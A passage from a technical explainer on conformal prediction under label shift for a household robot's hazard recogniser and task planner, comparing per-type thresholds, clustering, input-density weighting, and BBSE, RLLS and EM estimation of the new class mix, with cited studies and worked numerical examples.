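The number of extra questions depends on which types the recogniser confuses. If it always divides its confidence in harmless scenes between "none" and poison, the robot asks about 66% of those scenes, up from 50% with the reweighted threshold. If it confuses harmless scenes only with heat, the share falls to 24%, because the threshold for heat is lower than the reweighted one. Separate thresholds can therefore reduce questions when the recogniser rarely mistakes harmless scenes for the type with the highest threshold.

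Podkopaev and Ramdas compared prediction-set sizes on their synthetic data with three overlapping types. They used a small neural network, a 10% miss rate for each type and 1,000 repetitions. With about 350 calibration points and an unchanged mix, separate thresholds produced larger sets than ordinary conformal prediction. When the mix changed, separate thresholds and reweighting by the true class ratios produced sets of about the same size. This comparison favours reweighting because no developer would know the true ratios, so the tie is a good result for separate thresholds.

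With about 100 calibration points, separate thresholds again gave larger sets. The rarest type made up about ten of these points, or 10%. If the points were drawn at random, roughly a third of the repetitions would have had fewer than nine of that type, too few for a usable threshold at a 10% miss rate.

### How many episodes each type needs

The p-value cannot fall below 1/(n_y+1), even when the new score is higher than every calibration score of that type. The robot can therefore rule out a type only if 1/(n_y+1) ≤ α_y, which requires at least 1/α_y − 1 calibration episodes of that type. With fewer, the threshold is infinite and every prediction set contains the type.

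This minimum makes a finite threshold possible, but the threshold may still be inaccurate. Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) calculate in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* that a class with ten examples and a 90% target has an 11% chance of coverage below 80%. Han and colleagues give a stricter rule that ensures, with a chosen probability, that all types meet their targets at once. They apply it to labelled data from the new environment, but under label shift the original calibration episodes work equally well. The last column of the table shows the results of their rule for three types and a probability of 95%.

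| Miss rate α_y | Minimum for a finite threshold | Total calibration set if the type has a 10% share | Minimum under the stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 90 | 46 |
| 5% | 19 | 190 | 94 |
| 1% | 99 | 990 | 477 |

A type that makes up 10% of a calibration set of 400 episodes has 40 episodes. That is enough for a finite threshold at a miss rate of 10% or 5%, but not at 1%, where every prediction set would include poison and the robot could never conclude on its own that a scene was safe. By the stricter rule, 40 episodes are too few even for the 10% target. The formula that Ding and colleagues use gives a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points for the poison miss rate, and about 13% of calibration sets would give a miss rate above 15%.

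The overall miss rate is steadier because the errors of the three thresholds partly cancel out. In the home with many poisons, its standard deviation is about 2.1 points, compared with 2.8 for the reweighted threshold. Splitting the calibration data by type therefore doesn't necessarily make the overall miss rate less stable.

Developers can also collect more episodes of only the rare type, since the separate thresholds do not depend on the proportions of each type in the calibration data. They would need 59 more poison episodes to reach 99. Labelling them would take about a quarter of an hour at the rate KnowNo's developers labelled single-step scenarios, but someone would first have to stage the scenes.

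### Many types or rare ones

Separate thresholds become impractical when there are hundreds of types with little data for each. Ding and colleagues proposed clustering types with similar score distributions and computing one threshold per cluster. They use part of the calibration data to describe each type by several quantiles of its scores, then group the types with k-means clustering. They compute the thresholds from the rest of the data. For types with too little data to cluster, they use a threshold computed from the whole calibration set.

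The experiments tested the method on image datasets with a 90% coverage target. The table shows results for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and for iNaturalist, whose 663 classes are families of species, some much rarer than others. The score was one minus the confidence. The gap is the average distance between a class's coverage and 90%, in percentage points. The size is the average number of answers in a prediction set.

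| Dataset and average examples per class | One threshold: gap / size | Separate thresholds: gap / size | Clusters: gap / size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 10 | 5.2 / 1.9 | 7.7 / 354.4 | 4.9 / 2.5 |
| ImageNet, 20 | 5.2 / 1.9 | 5.4 / 23.0 | 3.9 / 2.7 |
| ImageNet, 75 | 5.2 / 1.9 | 2.8 / 4.2 | 2.8 / 2.7 |
| iNaturalist, 75 | 7.0 / 3.2 | 4.8 / 55.3 | 5.3 / 3.8 |

Ding and colleagues recommend clustering classes when there are about 20 to 75 examples per class, and setting separate thresholds when even the rarest class has at least 100. With fewer than about ten per class, they see no alternative to a single threshold. These recommendations assume that the mix of classes stays the same. If it changes, using a single unweighted threshold brings back the original problem.

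Clustering also weakens the protection against label shift. Its exact guarantee applies to each cluster as a whole, so a change in the mix within a cluster can reduce coverage. If the score distributions of the types in a cluster differ by at most ε at any threshold, each type still has coverage of at least 1−α−ε, and so does any mix of them. But types that were too rare to cluster have no such protection, and for a household robot these may include the worst hazards. Clustering also isn't meant for a recogniser with only three types. With 40 episodes of the rarest type, the rule Ding and colleagues use to choose the number of clusters gives zero clusters.

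Developers can instead group types by what they already know about them. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) concludes that clustering by scores is better for conformal prediction, while a known hierarchy of classes gives more insight into the underlying process. For a robot, a hierarchy can also usefully include a type with hardly any data. Drain cleaner could share a threshold with bleach even if the developers recorded it only three times. The shared threshold would be too low for drain cleaner if it were much harder for the recogniser to identify than bleach.

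*Conformal Prediction for Class-wise Coverage via Augmented Label Rank Calibration* (Shi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) keeps a separate score threshold for each type and adds a rank condition. A type enters the set only if its score is low enough and the recogniser ranks it among its top k answers, where k can differ between types. Suppose the recogniser ranks poison first or second in 97% of poison scenes. With k = 2, the rank condition wrongly excludes poison in the other 3%, so the developers set the score threshold for a 7% miss rate to keep the total miss rate at or below 10%. The proof assumes the 3% is known, but in practice developers have to estimate it.

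Across four image datasets with unbalanced training data, the rank condition made prediction sets 24% smaller on average than those from the better of separate thresholds and clustering. On one version of CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the average set had 22 answers, compared with 51 for separate thresholds and 38 for clustering. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the sets were the same size as with separate thresholds, so a recogniser with a handful of hazard types may gain nothing. Shi and colleagues kept the calibration data balanced, so these experiments do not show how well the method works when a type has few calibration episodes.

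Han and colleagues mention Kandinsky conformal prediction, which Bairaktari and co-authors introduced in 2025 and which allows an episode to belong to more than one group. This could help with scenes that contain several hazards, such as a bottle of bleach next to a hot stove.

### Separate thresholds for a planner

A planner's prediction set contains plans, so the robot cannot tell from a candidate answer which type's threshold to use. If the robot knows the type before it acts, for example because the person chose a task from a menu, it can look up the threshold.

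If the type is hidden, a planner can apply the highest threshold of any type to every plan. This guarantees the target for each type but is very cautious. The planner in the earlier example would use the threshold of 2.51 throughout, and its miss rates for the three task types would be 0.03%, 1% and 10%. In the home where the third type makes up 40% of episodes, the overall miss rate would be 4.2%, less than half the rate the developers would accept. The reweighted planner with the same safeguard for hidden types had a threshold of 1.74, so it would ask far fewer questions.

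### Choosing between overall and per-type coverage

The two approaches differ on whether an overall error rate is an acceptable target when some errors do much more harm than others. Ding and colleagues give the example of a system that suggests diagnoses from head scans. Its sets contain the correct diagnosis 90% of the time but never include rare and potentially fatal conditions such as a brain haemorrhage, so no doctor would want to use it. In their test on ImageNet, a single threshold gave overall coverage of 89.8%, but coverage was 99.2% for flamingos and 50.8% for water jugs.

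The argument for an overall target is that people who have to answer too many questions may start to confirm whatever the robot suggests, or switch it off. The number of extra questions needed to prevent one missed hazard depends on the home. The table compares the two invented homes, again assuming that the recogniser confuses harmless scenes only with poison.

| Per 1,000 scenes | Many poisons, reweighted | Many poisons, separate | Few hazards, reweighted | Few hazards, separate |
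|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed poisons | 88 | 40 | 10 | 2 |
| Missed heat hazards | 10 | 20 | 19 | 8 |
| False alarms in harmless scenes | 2 | 40 | 71 | 90 |
| Questions about harmless scenes | 199 | 265 | 56 | 596 |

In the home with many poisons, separate thresholds prevent a net 38 missed hazards but add 104 false alarms and questions. That is fewer than three extra interruptions per missed hazard prevented, which most families would probably accept. In the home with few hazards, they add about 30 interruptions per missed hazard prevented, and the robot asks about more than half of all scenes. A family with small children might still find this worthwhile, but a couple who lock up their cleaning products might not.

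Developers can adjust this trade-off by changing α_y. If they allowed a 20% miss rate for poison, the robot in the home with few hazards would miss four poisons per 1,000 scenes instead of two, but it would ask 399 needless questions instead of 596. In the home with many poisons, the same setting would raise the overall miss rate to 14%. For hazards that can kill, it seems best to set α_y according to the possible harm and accept the extra questions. For ambiguous instructions, where a mistake usually means the robot fetches the wrong bowl, an overall target is probably good enough.

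## Weighting by observed inputs, and why it fails when the type is hidden

Developers can also weight the calibration scores by what the robot observes, such as camera images and the wording of requests. They can do this without knowing the new mix or having anyone label data in the home. The method works well when the input shows the type of episode. When the type is hidden, as with an unmarked bottle that may or may not contain bleach, the correction is too small. In the invented kitchen, most of the extra misses remain after weighting.

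### Weights that need no labels

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues developed the method for covariate shift in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019). Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes from p(x) to q(x) but p(y|x) stays the same. An episode with input x is then q(x)/p(x) times as likely in the home as in the calibration data, so its score gets that weight. The threshold is computed from the weighted scores as it was with class ratios, and coverage is again at least 1−α if the weights are correct.

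The robot can see a new episode's input, so it knows the episode's weight and can use one threshold for every candidate answer. This helps planners because every combination of instruction and scene has an input weight, even though a plan has no class ratio.

To estimate the weights, developers train a classifier to distinguish calibration images from unlabelled images taken in the home. If the classifier gives an image a probability c(x) of coming from the home, the odds c(x)/(1−c(x)) are proportional to q(x)/p(x), and the constant cancels. An image with a probability of 75% has odds of three, so it counts three times as much as one with a probability of 50%.

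Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 noise measurements of aircraft wing sections, each with five features. They resampled the test data to favour certain feature values and repeated the experiment 5,000 times with a 90% target. Without weights, average coverage fell from 90.2% on the original data to 82.2% on the shifted data. The true weights raised it to 90.8%, and estimated weights to 91.0%. Coverage varied more between repetitions than without a shift, and the smaller effective sample size fully explained the difference. When there was no shift, weights from a logistic regression did almost no harm.

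*A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) reports a similar result from simulations with ten features. Unweighted methods could miss the target coverage substantially when the spread of the inputs changed, but weighting them restored overall coverage. Both studies kept p(y|x) fixed by design, so they show how well the method works when its assumption is true.

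### When the robot can read the type from the input

"Wash the dishes" and "fold the laundry" are different types of task, and the words reveal which is which. The type is then a function of the input, g(x). If everything else within each type stays the same, the joint distribution in the home is

q(x, y) = w(g(x)) · p(x, y),

where y is the correct plan. The weight depends only on the input, so p(y|x) does not change. A new mix of visible types is therefore a covariate shift, and a simple one, because the weight takes only as many values as there are types.

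Bhattacharyya and Barber (2024), in *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction*, studied this case. Their example is a survey of a city's students in which some schools are overrepresented, but the sampling within each school is random. In their method, each calibration score from group k gets the mass q_k/n_k, where q_k is the group's share in the new environment and n_k is its number of calibration episodes. The threshold follows from these masses as before, except that they reserve none for the new episode. The guarantee falls slightly short of the target because each group has a limited number of calibration episodes, and reserving mass for the new episode would not close the gap:

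coverage ≥ 1 − α − max q_k/n_k.

Suppose a planner handles tidying, laundry and dishes, with the same invented figures as the three hazards. The calibration set has 280 tidying episodes, 80 laundry episodes and 40 dishes episodes, and the tasks' shares in the home are 40%, 20% and 40%. The largest value of q_k/n_k is 0.40/40 = 0.01, so coverage is at least 89% for a 90% target. Developers who want the full 90% can set α to 0.09.

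This bound is much tighter than the one Lei and Candès proved in 2021 for input weights in general, which limits the loss to half the average error of the weights. If the developers estimated the calibration shares from another 400 episodes, their bound would allow an average loss of about 3.7 percentage points in the example. With K equally common groups and n calibration episodes, the older bound shrinks in proportion to √(K/n), while the new one shrinks in proportion to 1/n as long as no group is too rare.

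The shares in the home are usually unknown too, but if the types are visible, the robot can estimate the shares by counting requests of each type. Bhattacharyya and Barber proved that using the observed shares from m requests lowers the coverage guarantee by at most a further 1/(m+1). After 199 requests this is half a percentage point, so coverage in the example is still at least about 88.5%. Nobody has to record whether the robot chose the right plan for those requests.

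Counting also has a privacy benefit. Tibshirani and colleagues describe a hospital that wants another hospital's predictions for its patients without sharing a sensitive characteristic, such as each patient's sex. The first hospital only has to report the fraction of its patients in each group, provided that the other data have the same distribution within each group at both hospitals. A household could similarly send the developers its task counts and keep the recordings at home.

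Counting cannot always restore coverage. Bhattacharyya and Barber constructed a worst case in which ten groups are equally common, but one has only a single calibration episode. Coverage is then 85% instead of 90%, however much data the other groups have. This happens only if the small group's scores lie right around the threshold, which Bhattacharyya and Barber consider unlikely in practice.

A type that the developers never recorded is a more serious problem. The method treats its scores as infinitely high, so the other types need a lower miss rate to compensate. If such a type accounts for 5% of episodes in the home, the miss rate for the rest must be at most 0.05/0.95, or 5.3%, to keep the overall rate at 10%. If it accounts for more than 10%, every prediction set contains every answer. Bhattacharyya and Barber proved that no method can avoid uninformative sets in this situation without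 further assumptions.

Since the threshold is the same for all groups, the robot doesn't need to know the type of the current episode, only the mix of types in the home and the type of each calibration episode. When types are hidden, nobody can count them. Partly clear instructions are an intermediate case, because a program that sorts them into types will make mistakes. Bhattacharyya and Barber leave noisy group labels to future work.

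### Why input weights undercorrect for hidden types

When the type is hidden, a change in the mix also changes the probability of each type given the input. In the earlier example, the unmarked bottle had a 42% probability of containing a poison in the old kitchen and 83% in the new one. Input weighting assumes that this probability stays at 42%.

To see what the input weights do instead, we write the distribution of inputs in the home as a sum over types. Under label shift,

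q(x) = Σ q(y) · p(x|y) = Σ w(y) · p(y) · p(x|y) = p(x) · Σ w(y) · p(y|x).

The last step uses Bayes' rule, which turns p(y) · p(x|y) into p(x) · p(y|x). Dividing by p(x) gives

q(x)/p(x) = Σ w(y) · p(y|x).

The input weight is therefore an average of the class ratios, weighted by how probable each type was for that input in the calibration data. For the bottle, it is 0.42 × 4 + 0.58 × 0.571, or 2. Every calibration episode with an unmarked bottle gets this weight, although the correct weight is 4 if the bottle contains bleach and 0.571 if it is harmless. The weighted data therefore contain the right number of unmarked bottles, but too few of them are poisonous.

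Each input weight is an average of the class ratios, so it lies between the smallest and largest of them and tends to be closer to one. The two corrections agree if the input determines the type, because p(y|x) is then one for the true type and zero for the others. They also agree if the input leaves doubt only between types with the same ratio. For example, if bleach and drain cleaner both become four times as common, each correction gives a weight of four even if the robot can't tell them apart.

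### The kitchen with the predicted type as the only input

The size of the error depends on how much the input reveals about the type. Suppose the recogniser in the invented kitchen logs one predicted type for each scene, with near ties logged as poison, and the developers use this prediction as the only input. The table shows how often the recogniser logs each type, given the true type, and the resulting input weights.

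| Predicted type | True type none | True type heat | True type poison | Share of predictions, calibration | Share of predictions, home | Input weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 15% | 20% | 68.0% | 47.0% | 0.69 |
| Heat | 6% | 80% | 10% | 21.2% | 22.4% | 1.06 |
| Poison | 4% | 5% | 70% | 10.8% | 30.6% | 2.83 |

Under the old mix, 7.0 of every 10.8 poison predictions are correct, or 65%. Under the new mix, 28.0 of every 30.6 are correct, or 92%. The covariate shift assumption is therefore false here, even though the recogniser misclassifies each type at the same rates as before.

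Tasche (2023), in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, gives a formula for the mix that a set of input weights implies. The implied share of a type is its calibration share times the average weight of its episodes. For poison this is

0.10 × (0.20 × 0.69 + 0.10 × 1.06 + 0.70 × 2.83) = 0.22.

The weighted calibration data therefore represent a home in which 22% of scenes contain a poison, while the true share is 40%. Poison episodes get an average weight of 2.2 instead of 4, and scenes without a hazard get 0.80 instead of 0.571. Heat scenes get 1.09 instead of 1, because the recogniser mistakes some of them for poisons.

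The resulting threshold also depends on which scenes the recogniser gets wrong. Suppose these are the scenes with the highest scores within each type, which is plausible because a high score means low confidence in the correct answer.

| Correction | Threshold | Overall miss rate in the home | Missed poisons per 1,000 scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 20.8% | 160 |
| Input weights | 1.14 | 17.5% | 140 |
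| Class ratios | 1.65 | 10.0% | 88 |

Input weighting removes less than a third of the excess misses. This is even worse than the implied share of 22% suggests, because the weights are low for the episodes that matter most. The recogniser logs 20% of the poisons in the calibration data as "none" because they look harmless. These have some of the highest scores and should get a weight of 4, but they get 0.69, so they count less than with no correction.

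In the earlier home with few hazards, the same weakness makes the robot too cautious, so it asks some needless questions. Input weights lower the threshold to about 0.89, while class ratios would lower it to 0.79. The overall miss rate of 7.7% is within the target. Undercorrection is therefore most dangerous in homes where the hazards that the recogniser handles badly have become more common.

Weighting by the whole image instead of the predicted type would help, since an image contains much more information. If every bottle had a legible label, perfect input weights would correct the shift fully, even if the recogniser often misread the labels. But an image can't show what is in an unmarked bottle, so some undercorrection would remain in any kitchen with unmarked bottles.

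Developers can't choose the right correction from unlabelled data alone because, as Tasche points out, such data can't distinguish label shift from covariate shift. In the example, the robot logs 47.0% "none", 22.4% heat and 30.6% poison. These shares fit a home with 40% poisons under label shift and a home with 22% poisons under covariate shift equally well. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) derives a two-sample diagnostic for the covariate-shift assumption. For a home like this one, any such check would need at least some episodes whose true type is known.

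### What causes what

Without labels, developers have to choose an assumption based on what they know about how the data arise. A common rule of thumb is to ask whether the type produces the input or the input produces the answer. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) connects label shift with predicting causes from their effects, and covariate shift with predicting effects from their causes. *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts* (2019) states the assumption behind label shift, that the way a label generates inputs does not depend on how common the label is, so a bottle of bleach looks the same whether a family owns one or ten.

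By this rule, a hazard recogniser should use class ratios, because the hazard produces the image. But the rule describes how images arise, and a particular change may have a different source. When the family in the earlier example runs the robot in the evening, poisons still produce their images, but p(x|y) changes because the images are darker. Both assumptions can also fail together. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) lists concept shift as a separate category, in which both p(x|y) and p(y|x) change.

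For instructions, causation runs in both directions. What a person wants determines the words, and the words and the scene together determine the correct plan. The direction matters little for "wash the dishes", because the plan follows from the request in almost any home, so p(y|x) stays the same when the task mix changes. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, notes that the covariate shift assumption holds whenever the input fully determines the label, even if the label caused the input.

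Input weighting can fail for vague requests because the words don't fully specify what the person wants. In an invented example, 80% of the people who say "bring me a drink" in the calibration data want coffee and 20% want juice. In a home with three children, the shares are 30% and 70%. If the request is as frequent as before and the kitchen looks the same, its input weight is one, so weighting makes no correction. A planner whose prediction set contains only coffee will now be wrong 70% of the time instead of 20%.

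The best choice therefore differs between parts of the same robot. Developers can count task types and use group weights when instructions are clear, but they need class ratios or separate thresholds for vague instructions and hidden hazards, even though those types are harder to count.

### Density ratios for images

Even where covariate shift is the right assumption, the weights are hard to estimate for images. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) describes weighting by input ratios as the standard tool for this kind of shift, but the guarantee depends on having good ratios. Problems can arise even with very few features. In the test on wing sections, a random forest sometimes assigned a probability of 1 to a data point coming from the shifted set, which would have given that point an infinite weight, so Tibshirani and colleagues had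 to keep the estimated probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99.

*Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (Wang and Goel, 2026) explains how a small shift can produce very large weights. Suppose 95% of a home's images come from the same distribution as the calibration images, and the other 5% show a corner that appears in only one in 10,000 calibration images. An image of that corner gets a weight of 0.95 + 0.05/0.0001, or about 501. A set of 400 calibration episodes will probably contain no image of the corner. If one episode does, its weight exceeds the combined weight of the other 399, which is about 379.

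Wang and Goel cap the weights, which makes the threshold more stable but loses some of the home's distribution. They apply the cap while estimating the ratios, estimate the lost share as one minus the average capped weight, and raise the coverage target to compensate. The cap has to be mild. In the running example, capping the weight of four at three would lose 10% of the home's distribution, as much as the entire permitted miss rate, while a cap of 3.8 would lose only 2%. They report that when some ratios were very large, coverage was closer to the target and more stable than with ordinary weighting, both on synthetic data and on iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs.

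Laghuvarapu and colleagues compared several ways to estimate the weights on drug-discovery data, using 64 features learned by a neural network. The test molecules were the 15% that differed most from the average molecule. Density estimation calculates how common each kind of input is in the calibration and test data and divides the two. Kernel mean matching finds capped weights that make the calibration inputs as a whole resemble the test inputs. The table shows the average gap between actual and target coverage, in percentage points, for targets from 50% to 90%.

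| Dataset | No weights | Density estimation, 64 features | Density estimation, 8 features | Logistic classifier | Kernel mean matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMES | 16.6 | 13.7 | 9.3 | 10.2 | 7.8 |
| Tox21 | 40.9 | 32.3 | 10.3 | 7.3 | 5.3 |
| BBB-Martins | 42.4 | 36.4 | 32.9 | 39.6 | 31.9 |
| hERG | 3.4 | 9.6 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| HIV | 18.5 | 29.1 | 14.5 | 29.7 | 8.7 |

On the HIV data, the logistic classifier and the 64-feature density estimate did worse than no correction. Kernel mean matching improved on unweighted calibration in all five datasets, but its average error on BBB-Martins was still 32 points. A selective version made no prediction for about half of the test molecules, those least like the calibration data. This reduced the error to 21.3 points on BBB-Martins and to between 0.9 and 6.5 points on the other four datasets. A household robot that did the same would have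 to ask for help in about half of all scenes.

The table also shows that density estimation worked better in every dataset after the number of features was cut from 64 to eight. Reducing a robot's camera images in the same way can undermine the method's assumption, however. Tasche (2022) proved in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* that covariate shift may no longer hold once the inputs lose information. For example, developers might reduce each image to whether it shows a bottle. If the home has more bottles labelled "bleach" and fewer labelled "juice", the probability of a poison given the full image stays the same, but the probability of a poison given "bottle" rises. In general, a reduction is safe only if it keeps everything the image reveals about the type.

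Label shift doesn't have this problem. If the distribution of images within each type stays the same, so does the distribution of anything computed from them, including the recogniser's predicted type. Developers can therefore validly estimate the class ratios from the predicted types alone, although a less accurate recogniser makes the estimates less precise.

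## Estimating the new mix from unlabelled episodes

Class ratios depend on q(y), the mix of episode types in the home, but families don't record the true type of every episode. The robot can log its predictions instead. Some are wrong, but the developers know from the calibration data how often the recogniser makes each kind of error. Under label shift these error rates are the same in the home, so the developers can use them to estimate q(y) from the logged predictions.

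Counting the recogniser's predictions gives the wrong mix. In the invented home, 40% of scenes contain a poison, but the recogniser logs poison in only 30.6% of them. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, by Lipton, Wang and Smola, describes the same problem in a clinic. A model trained on data in which 0.1% of patients had pneumonia flags 5% of patients one January. The true rate is probably higher, because a model trained on so few cases tends to predict no pneumonia when an X-ray is unclear.

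### Why predicted types reveal the mix

A scene logged as poison may contain a poison, but it may also be a heat scene or a harmless scene that the recogniser got wrong. With the error rates from the previous section, the share of home scenes logged as poison is

0.04 · q(none) + 0.05 · q(heat) + 0.70 · q(poison).

The same reasoning applies to every predicted type ŷ:

q(ŷ) = Σ p(ŷ|y) · q(y),

where the sum runs over the true types. Because the rates p(ŷ|y) are the same in both places, the frequencies of the predicted types are a mixture of the columns of the confusion matrix, and the unknown mix supplies the weights. With three types, there are three equations for three unknowns.

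Epidemiologists used the two-type version long before machine learning. Lipton and colleagues trace it to a 1966 paper by Buck and Gart on screening tests. If a test flags a fraction r of the population, and it flags a fraction t of the sick and f of the healthy, then the share of sick people is

(r − f) / (t − f).

This formula is called the adjusted count in the literature on quantification, which estimates the proportions of classes instead of the class of each item. For poison against everything else, t is 0.70 and f is 0.042 in the calibration data, so with r = 0.306 the formula gives 40.1%. The estimate is slightly off because "everything else" combines harmless and heat scenes, which have different false positive rates, and their proportions have changed.

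*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) shows that the logged signal can be anything computed from the input, not just a guess of the type, as long as its distributions for the different types are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted combination of the others. This is useful for planners, which output plans instead of types. Suppose that at a fixed threshold a planner asks for help with 20% of plain instructions and 80% of vague ones. If it asks about 50% of instructions in a new home, the adjusted count gives (0.50 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.50, so half of the instructions there are vague. For more than two types, the developers need a richer signal, such as the language model's answer to a second prompt that asks it to name the type of task.

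### Solving for the class ratios

Lipton and colleagues turned this idea into a method for modern classifiers, Black Box Shift Estimation (BBSE), which needs no access to the model beyond its predictions.

1. Run the recogniser on labelled episodes that it did not see in training. For each pair of types, record the share C(i, j) of all episodes in which the prediction is i and the true type is j.
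2. Run the same recogniser on unlabelled episodes from the home, and record the share q̂(i) of predictions of each type.
3. Solve the linear system Cw = q̂ for the class ratios w, and set any negative ratios to zero.
4. Multiply each ratio by the type's calibration share p(y) to get the new mix.

The solution consists of ratios because the entries of C already include the calibration shares. In the example, the robot logs 500 unlabelled episodes, of which it classifies 235 as harmless, 112 as heat and 153 as poison. The system is

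0.630 · w(none) + 0.030 · w(heat) + 0.020 · w(poison) = 0.470
0.042 · w(none) + 0.160 · w(heat) + 0.010 · w(poison) = 0.224
0.028 · w(none) + 0.010 · w(heat) + 0.070 · w(poison) = 0.306.

The solution is w = (0.571, 1, 4), so the mix in the home is (0.40, 0.20, 0.40).

These counts are the averages the true mix would produce, and real counts would vary around them. If the developers knew the confusion matrix exactly, the estimated share of poisons would have a standard deviation of about 3.1 percentage points. Counting the true types of 500 labelled episodes would give a standard deviation of 2.2 points, so the lack of labels adds only about 0.9 points.

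The confusion matrix is the bigger problem. If it comes from 400 calibration episodes, only 40 of them show how the recogniser responds to poisons, and the standard deviation rises to about 5.5 points. Logging more scenes in the home hardly helps, because the standard deviation would still be 4.5 points with an unlimited number. The developers may also need to split their labelled data, since the ratios and the threshold usually come from separate sets. Lee and colleagues, for example, divided theirs equally among training the model, estimating the ratios and calibrating the threshold. If only half of the 400 episodes were used for the confusion matrix, the standard deviation would be about 7.1 points.

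Lipton and colleagues advise collecting equal numbers of each type when developers can choose their labelled examples. Dividing 400 episodes equally among the three hazards would reduce the standard deviation from 5.5 points to about 4.1.

### Shrinking uncertain estimates

When there is little data, the estimated matrix may be close to singular, meaning that one column is almost a combination of the others. Solving the system directly can then turn small errors in the counts into large errors in the ratios. In *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues proposed a regularised version, RLLS, that pulls the estimate towards "no shift".

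They write the ratios as w = 1 + θ, where θ is the amount of shift for each type, and choose the θ that minimises

‖Cθ − (q̂ − C1)‖ + Δ · ‖θ‖.

Here 1 is a vector of ones, so C1 contains the frequencies of predicted types in the calibration data. The first term measures how badly the estimate fits the home's predictions, and the second penalises large shifts. The penalty Δ depends on how uncertain the confusion matrix is. The final ratios are 1 + λθ, where λ lies between zero and one and should be small when the robot has logged few episodes.

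In the running example, θ is (−0.429, 0, 3) without a penalty. Setting λ = 0.5 gives ratios of 0.786, 1 and 2.5, which correspond to a home where 25% of scenes contain a poison. Shrinking the estimate this way makes sense for training an accurate classifier, which was Azizzadenesheli and colleagues' aim. It is questionable for a safety threshold, because the threshold will be too low if poisons really have become more common. Developers might prefer to collect more data first, or to use a separate threshold for each type until they have it.

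The developers can check whether the mix has changed by comparing the two sets of predictions with a standard two-sample test. Lipton and colleagues proved that, if the confusion matrix is invertible and the other conditions of their method hold, the mix has changed if and only if the frequencies of the predicted types have changed. In the example, the share logged as poison rises from 10.8% to 30.6%, a difference of nearly eight standard errors. For mixes that change only occasionally, Lipton and colleagues suggest correcting only after such a test detects a shift, because an unnecessary correction adds error.

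### Expectation-maximisation

In its basic form, BBSE uses only the recogniser's top answer. Suppose the recogniser assigns a 45% probability of poison to one scene and 1% to another, and logs both as "none". The first scene is much better evidence that poisons have become common, but BBSE counts both scenes the same way. Expectation-maximisation (EM) can use the full probabilities. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) credits the algorithm to a 2002 paper by Saerens and co-authors.

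1. Start with the old mix as the estimate of the new one.
2. For every unlabelled episode, apply the Bayes correction described earlier to the model's probabilities, using the current estimates of the class ratios.
3. Average the corrected probabilities over all episodes. The averages are the new estimate of the mix.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

To compare EM with BBSE, suppose the robot again logs only the predicted type. In the calibration data, a scene logged as poison contains one with probability 64.8%. The figure is 4.7% for scenes logged as heat and 2.9% for scenes logged as harmless. All ratios equal one at the start, so the first step simply averages these probabilities over the 500 home episodes:

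(153 × 0.648 + 112 × 0.047 + 235 × 0.029) / 500 ≈ 0.22.

The estimated ratio for poison is now 2.2 instead of 1, so the probability that a scene logged as poison actually contains a poison rises from 65% to 82%. This raises the next average.

| Estimate | None | Heat | Poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old mix | 70.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| After step 1 | 55.9% | 21.8% | 22.3% |
| After step 2 | 47.6% | 21.4% | 31.0% |
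| After step 3 | 43.7% | 20.8% | 35.5% |
| After step 4 | 41.8% | 20.5% | 37.7% |
| Limit | 40.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% |

The first estimate, 22%, is the same as the share implied by input weighting in the previous section, because averaging the uncorrected probabilities amounts to assuming covariate shift. A developer who only averages the recogniser's confidence over the home's log makes this mistake, which the later steps of EM correct.

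EM finds the mix under which the logged inputs are most probable, so researchers also call the method maximum likelihood. It searches for the ratios that maximise

Σ log( Σ w(y) · p(y|x) ),

where the outer sum runs over the unlabelled episodes and the inner sum over the types. Alexandari and colleagues proved that this function is concave. It therefore has no false peaks at which the algorithm could get stuck, and developers can use any standard convex optimiser instead of EM. When the only input is the predicted type and the solution of Cw = q̂ contains no negative ratios, EM converges to that solution, as it does here. EM's estimates can never be negative.

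### Why the probabilities must be calibrated

A recogniser's probabilities are calibrated if they match the actual frequencies. For instance, among calibration scenes to which it assigns 50% none, 10% heat and 40% poison, the true labels should occur in those proportions. (This is separate from calibrating the conformal threshold.) Neural networks are often miscalibrated because they are too confident.

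BBSE works even with badly calibrated probabilities because the confusion matrix measures the recogniser's errors directly. Garg and colleagues proved that maximum likelihood converges to the true ratios if the probabilities are calibrated jointly across types, not just for each type separately, and the confusion matrix built from them is invertible.

They also work out an example with two equally common types, in which the error of the estimated ratios is proportional to both the miscalibration and the size of the shift. In an invented case of this kind, a model is right 84% of the time but always assigns 95% to its answer. If one type makes up 90% of the episodes in a new home, maximum likelihood estimates its share at only 80%. The model's probabilities imply a 5% error rate instead of the true 16%, so the algorithm counts most misclassified episodes as the type the model predicted. With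 an overconfident hazard recogniser, the algorithm could underestimate a rise in poisons in the same way.

Alexandari and colleagues therefore calibrate the probabilities before running EM. The usual method, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores by a single number fitted on labelled data, which makes all its probabilities more or less extreme. They found that this often leaves some types with too much probability on average. Their preferred version, bias-corrected temperature scaling, also adds a separate constant to each type's raw score.

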